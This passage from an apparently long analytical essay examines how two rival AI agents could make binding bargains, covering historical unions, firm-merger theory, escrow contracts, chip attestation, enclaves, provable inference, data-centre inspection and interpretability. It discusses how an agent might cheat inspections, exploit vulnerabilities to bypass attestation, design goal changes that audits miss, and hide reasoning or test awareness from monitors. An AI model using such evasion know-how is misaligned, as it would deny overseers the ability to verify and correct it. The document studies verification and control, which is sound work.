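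Holding 8 percent of the seats did not guarantee Scotland a proportional share of what the parliament decided, because its 45 members could lose every vote. Similarly, a successor that maximises a weighted sum of its makers' utilities may give nothing to the maker with the smaller weight. Scotland kept what it did largely because its courts, church and schools survived and people were prepared to defend them. Those institutions also made it possible to reverse part of the merger. Scotland regained a parliament in 1999 and voted on independence in 2014, when 55 percent chose to stay in the union. Two AI agents that shut down after building a successor could not reverse any of their merger.

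War between England and Scotland ended after the union, apart from risings that tried to restore the old royal family. The union has lasted more than three centuries, but the two kingdoms might have avoided war without it, since a shared monarch had already kept them at peace for much of the previous century.

### Why firms merge

Companies merge far more often than countries, and economists have a theory of why they merge that addresses a problem much like A and B's. This is the hold-up problem, which Yao and colleagues tested on AI agents. Once a firm has invested for one partner, that partner can demand better terms. From the 1970s, Oliver Williamson argued that contracts could not fully prevent this, because no contract can cover every situation. He proposed putting both sides under common ownership, so that managers could settle disputes by instruction instead of renegotiating.

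Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that people keep pursuing their own interests after a merger. They defined ownership as the right to decide how an asset is used in situations the contract doesn't cover. A merger transfers this right from the seller to the buyer, which protects the buyer's investments but gives the seller less reason to invest.

Suppose a supplier and its customer can each make an investment that costs 4 and adds 6 to their joint gains, and no contract can specify either investment. If they stay separate and split the gains equally afterwards, each gets back 3 for spending 4, so neither invests. If the customer buys the supplier's factory and can then use it without the supplier's consent, it keeps the full 6 from its own investment, so it invests. The supplier's manager, now an employee, still has no reason to invest. The merger raises their joint profit from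 0 to 2, but both investments together would have brought 4. The party whose investment matters more should therefore own the merged company.

A merged successor could avoid this loss if its makers actually shut down, because neither would be left with interests of its own. Firms can't do that, but they have courts that record who owns the factory and stop the previous owner from taking it back.

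The most famous example, General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body, is weaker than textbooks long suggested. In 1919 General Motors bought 60 percent of Fisher Body and signed a ten-year contract for car bodies at cost plus 17.6 percent, and in 1926 it bought the rest. Ronald Coase and several others reexamined the records in 2000 and found little sign that Fisher had exploited the contract, for instance by refusing to build plants near those of General Motors. Economists had for years given this as the reason for the full merger. Paul Joskow's studies of American power plants in the 1980s are better evidence. Plants built beside a single coal mine, where each side depended heavily on the other, were more likely than other plants to own their supplier or to sign a very long contract with it. Many of them managed with only a contract, so even a serious risk of hold-up does not always require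 a merger.

### Cases missing from the record

Known examples of shifting power include more wars and tense negotiations than quiet adjustments. Chadefaux attributes this gap to quiet restraint, which he thinks may also explain why states almost never strike first to forestall an attack. He cites the Duc de Choiseul, the eighteenth-century French foreign minister who kept France's navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. No treaty recorded this restraint, so a historian who looked only for treaties would miss it.

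It is hard to know how much such a case proves. France and Britain were at war again by 1778, and nobody knows whether a larger French fleet would have started the war sooner. Many shifts in power may also have passed peacefully because the weaker side never thought of attacking. Those cases leave no record either, and it would be a mistake to count them as successes for any fix.

Historical cases are even less informative about promises in source code, because no government or company could examine how its partner would decide. The Washington conference came closest to an exception. American codebreakers read the telegrams between Tokyo and its negotiators and learned that Japan would accept 60 percent if pressed, so the Americans held out for that figure and got it. They could learn from the telegrams what the Japanese government would settle for in 1921, but not what a different government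 would want in 1934.

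## Systems in use: escrow, attestation and inspection

The countries that signed the Washington treaty could expect foreign observers to notice a new battleship. AI agents would have to notice a hidden data centre, an altered program or a successor with the wrong goals, all of which are easier to conceal. By December 2026 developers had built some tools that might help, but few were ready to support a bargain between rivals.

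| Tool | Fix it would support | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts that hold payments between AI agents | Escrow | In use on an unknown scale, under a draft standard |
| Chips that report which software they are running | Readable source code | On sale, but not practical for the largest models |
| Mathematical proof of which model gave an answer | Readable source code | Prototype |
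| Monitoring of a rival's data centres | Limits on computing power | Design |
| Chips that enforce an agreement themselves | Limits on computing power | Design |
| Translation of a model's internal activity into text | Merged successor | In use at Anthropic, but not reliable enough to depend on |

### Escrow between AI agents

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Crapis and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that software agents were already using such programs to make binding commitments, with millions to billions of dollars at stake. It also warned of security problems, for example that whoever decides the order of transactions on a blockchain can profit by putting their own first.

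Davide Crapis later helped to write a draft standard for escrow between AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain. According to Live Bitcoin News, the Ethereum Foundation's decentralised AI team developed it with a project called Virtuals Protocol. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, describe a sequence with four main steps:

1. **Deposit.** A client names a provider, an evaluator and a deadline. Once the price is set, the client pays it into the contract and cannot withdraw it before the deadline.
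2. **Delivery.** The provider does the work and submits a reference to it. This can be a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. **Check.** The evaluator approves or rejects the work.
4. **Release.** Approval sends the money to the provider, and rejection returns it to the client. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund.

Only the evaluator's approval can release the payment. The evaluator may be a third party, another program or even the client. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest evaluator could approve or reject anything, and the standard has no procedure for disputes. For valuable jobs, they recommend relying on the evaluator's reputation or requiring it to put up its own money.

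At least one company, AgentLux, says it uses a contract of this kind for services between agents. Another project's documentation, *ERC-8183 Agentic Commerce*, describes a version that takes a 1 percent fee from each completed job. There appear to be no public figures for how much money these contracts hold. CryptoSlate, a cryptocurrency news site, judged the standard narrower than the term "agentic commerce" implies. In the online discussion of *ERC-8183*, a commenter objected that it handles single jobs but not continuing ones, such as an investment that the provider opens now and closes later.

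The sample code published with the standard also lets an administrator replace the contract's program while it is holding deposits, and raise the fees to 100 percent of the payment after the provider has delivered the work. Developers can remove these powers from their own versions, but an agent that relies on the sample code has to trust the administrator as well as the evaluator.

### Why a contract can't verify restraint

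A and B could adapt the standard to hold a bond. B would be the client and deposit the bond, which must be worth more than the 0.3 that B gains by breaking the original deal. A would be the provider, and its "work" would be evidence that B had attacked. If the evaluator accepted the evidence, A would receive the bond. If the deadline passed without a breach, B would get it back.

This arrangement favours B whenever something goes wrong. The evaluator can release the bond only after A submits its evidence, and anyone can trigger B's refund after the deadline. If B wins the fight and silences either A or the evaluator until the deadline, it loses nothing.

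The agents could instead use the contract in the usual way, with A depositing a payment that B earns by keeping the deal. That makes B's promise credible but does not help A. B gets 0.4 from the deal and 0.7 from fighting, so A would have to pay it 0.3. A's total would fall from 1.6 to 1.3, no more than it could expect from the best credible peace without a contract.

Either way, the evaluator has to find out what B did. A contract can confirm a payment because the payment is an entry in the same ledger, but an attack on a data centre or a secret training run leaves no such entry. Restraint is even harder to confirm than a breach, because a single piece of evidence can show that B attacked, but the evaluator has to rule out everything B might have done to show that it held back. The evaluator can be a program that checks a mathematical proof, which works well if the job is a specific computation,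 but a proof that B ran one computation does not show that it ran no others.

### How attestation works

For A to rely on a promise in B's source code, A has to know that B is still running that code. Attestation can show this in three steps. First, B's machine hashes each layer of its software, from the code that starts the computer up to the application. A chip in the machine then signs these hashes with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer controls, usually along with a random number that A has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old statement. Finally, A checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expected.

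A could therefore read B's program in round 1, record its hash, and check in round 2 that the same program was still running. For a neural network, a matching hash would confirm that the parameter file had not changed. If A had already tested that network, A would know that the test results still applied to the model in use.

In May 2026, the AI safety nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety gathered more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss such methods. According to their summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), modern processors and some AI chips already support attestation, but it is not yet practical for training or running the most powerful models at scale because their parameters take up several terabytes of memory.

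Attestation also requires trusting the company that designed the chip and looks after its keys. If B obtained a signing key, it could produce a valid statement about software it was not running. Most current systems also offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip, and B would have its chips in its own buildings.

Software with a correct hash can still be insecure. According to the workshop summary, Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In round 2, B might find a flaw that neither agent could have found in round 1, and use it to get around the locked program without changing the hash. AI may also make it easier to prove that software has no such flaws, which would help A if the agents proved this before signing.

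Even perfect attestation covers only the machines that B declares, and the hash of a neural network does not show how the network will behave in situations A has not tested.

### The enclave pilot

Attestation is more useful when it protects a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner should be unable to read. Two agents could put their secrets into an enclave and receive only an agreed result. A could then test B's model without getting a copy of it or showing B the test questions.

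*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a pilot of this kind that the nonprofit OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Anthropic wanted to keep its model private, and the institute wanted to protect its test questions. The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, as a stand-in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a biology dataset as a stand-in for the institute's questions.

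Each side first published a mock version of its material, with the right format but invented contents. A researcher used the mock versions to write the test. Both organisations then read and signed the code. They could also check the attestation of the enclave, which ran on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. The real model and data went into the enclave through an encrypted channel, the researcher received the results, and the enclave shut down.

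The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, so most of the time went on agreeing what to run. Trask and colleagues say the enclave itself slows the chip by less than 5 percent.

The pilot shows that two organisations can jointly run a test on material that neither reveals to the other. It is weak evidence that rivals could do the same with a powerful model, because the participants wanted the pilot to succeed and the researcher could see the model's full architecture. Rivals would have to examine the test code much more carefully, because a few hidden lines could leak part of the model or its data. They would also have to agree on whose attestation service to trust, whereas the pilot used services from NVIDIA and Microsoft.

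### Proofs that don't rely on a chip

Cryptography could remove the need to trust a chip maker. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a system called FlashProve. A developer first commits to a model, which fixes its parameters. Each answer can then come with a proof that this model produced it. Others can check this type of proof without seeing the parameters.

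Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the FlashProve prototype has an overhead of 70 to 95 times. At that rate, an hour of a model's work would take roughly three to four days to prove on the same hardware. This is still much faster than earlier proofs, which took many orders of magnitude longer than the work itself. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could eventually help check whether developers are obeying rules on the pace of AI development.

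The overhead may not matter much to A and B, since A mainly needs proof of one decision, which is how B's model divides the second prize. Connecting that decision to B's actions is harder. B could prove that the agreed model decided to leave A its 0.6, then ignore the decision and attack with another system.

A method that needs less computation is to rerun some of the model's work on another machine and compare the answers. However, the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, for example because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. At the AViD workshop, Roy Rinberg, who also worked on FlashProve, presented a prototype that deals with this problem.

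### Inspecting a rival's data centres

Checking that B has kept to a limit on computing power means monitoring whole data centres, including those whose owner may be trying to cheat. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a way for rival governments to do this. The design assumes that neither government will trust a chip from the other, or a commercial enclave whose maker might be unable to resist its own government or a foreign one.

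In one proposed design, devices called network taps would record the traffic between computers in a data centre. The owner would keep the records and give the inspecting side only signed hashes of them. Later, the inspectors would choose some hashes at random, and the owner would have to produce the matching records inside a sealed room with no outside connection. Computers there would repeat the work to check that it explained the traffic, then release only the information both sides had agreed to disclose. Each side would rely on simple devices it had made itself, and guards, cameras and inspections would protect the equipment from tampering.

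Cankaya wants a system that governments could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors. The system can miss some violations, as long as the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain from cheating.

The two-round example gives a rough idea of how high that chance must be. Suppose A takes the whole first prize and B agrees to limit its power so that A keeps a 0.4 chance in round 2. B then expects 0.5, the same as it could get by fighting in that round. If B secretly keeps its full strength, it expects 0.7. If A discovers this while A is still strong and both prizes are at stake, A attacks and B expects only 0.3. B therefore gains by cheating unless A has at least an even chance of catching it in time. If inspectors check one workload in a thousand, they have an even chance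 of catching B once it has run about 700 forbidden workloads. A secret training run would involve far more than that, but planning an attack might not.

Inspections deter B only while B needs to hide its actions. Cankaya assumes that cheaters want to avoid detection, which is reasonable for governments that still fear each other. By round 2, B may be strong enough to break the deal openly, so inspection is more useful for limiting B's growth than for protecting A afterwards.

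False alarms are another danger, because a software error or a cosmic ray that changes one bit in memory can cause a hash mismatch, just as cheating can. If A treated every mismatch as a breach, it could start a needless fight, but if it accepted too many excuses, B could pass off cheating as malfunction. Cankaya suggests testing the system to learn which errors are common, and agreeing beforehand on how to investigate them. The proposal is a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes in it. It also wouldn't cover a secret data centre, which would have no taps.

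*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to monitor how each AI chip is used. The processor's design would be public, and the parties could update the rules it enforced. If the processor could block forbidden work, A would not have to punish B afterwards, so the limit might still hold once B was stronger.

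This still appears to be only a design. Cankaya avoids depending on new chips because they take years to produce and nobody can yet prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden changes. B would also hold the chips while its engineering skills improved, so an enclosure that was secure in round 1 might not be secure in round 2.

### Checking what a successor wants

A and B can watch each other build a merged successor and use attestation to confirm that it is running, but they need a different kind of inspection to learn whether it will pursue the agreed mix of their goals. Interpretability researchers try to answer questions like this by studying the activity inside a neural network.

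Two leading interpretability teams have turned away from trying to explain a whole network, the kind of explanation that would help A and B most. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and now concentrates on research that should help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains.

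Partial methods have made more progress. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a language model's internal activity into text using two copies of the model. One copy describes a pattern of activity in words, the other tries to rebuild the pattern from that description, and both are trained to make the rebuilt pattern accurate. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A and B would want to know whether their successor does this before relying on any test of it.

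But the training does not directly reward truthful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings from the Claude examination with other methods, and A and B would have to do the same. Anthropic now uses such tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A can accept only about a 6 percent chance that the successor serves neither agent's goals, and nobody can yet show that a powerful model's risk is that low.

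A model's written reasoning is easier to read, but it is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

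Outside reviewers may also see very little. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's account of whether its models might act against its wishes. The METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a rival in A's position would want to examine the model itself, and would not give B a veto.

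Comparing two versions of a model may be easier than understanding one from scratch. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked at how further training changed a model's individual neurons, which helped auditors find hidden behaviours. They also tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. B therefore could not reassure A just by training a dangerous skill out of its model.

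If A and B kept a copy of a successor from each stage of its training, they could make the same kind of comparison and would have a good chance of spotting a crude attempt to change its goals halfway through. However, researchers had deliberately trained the hidden behaviours in Shone and Dunlap's experiments into open models, and a rising agent that knew about the method could try to design a change that the comparison would miss.
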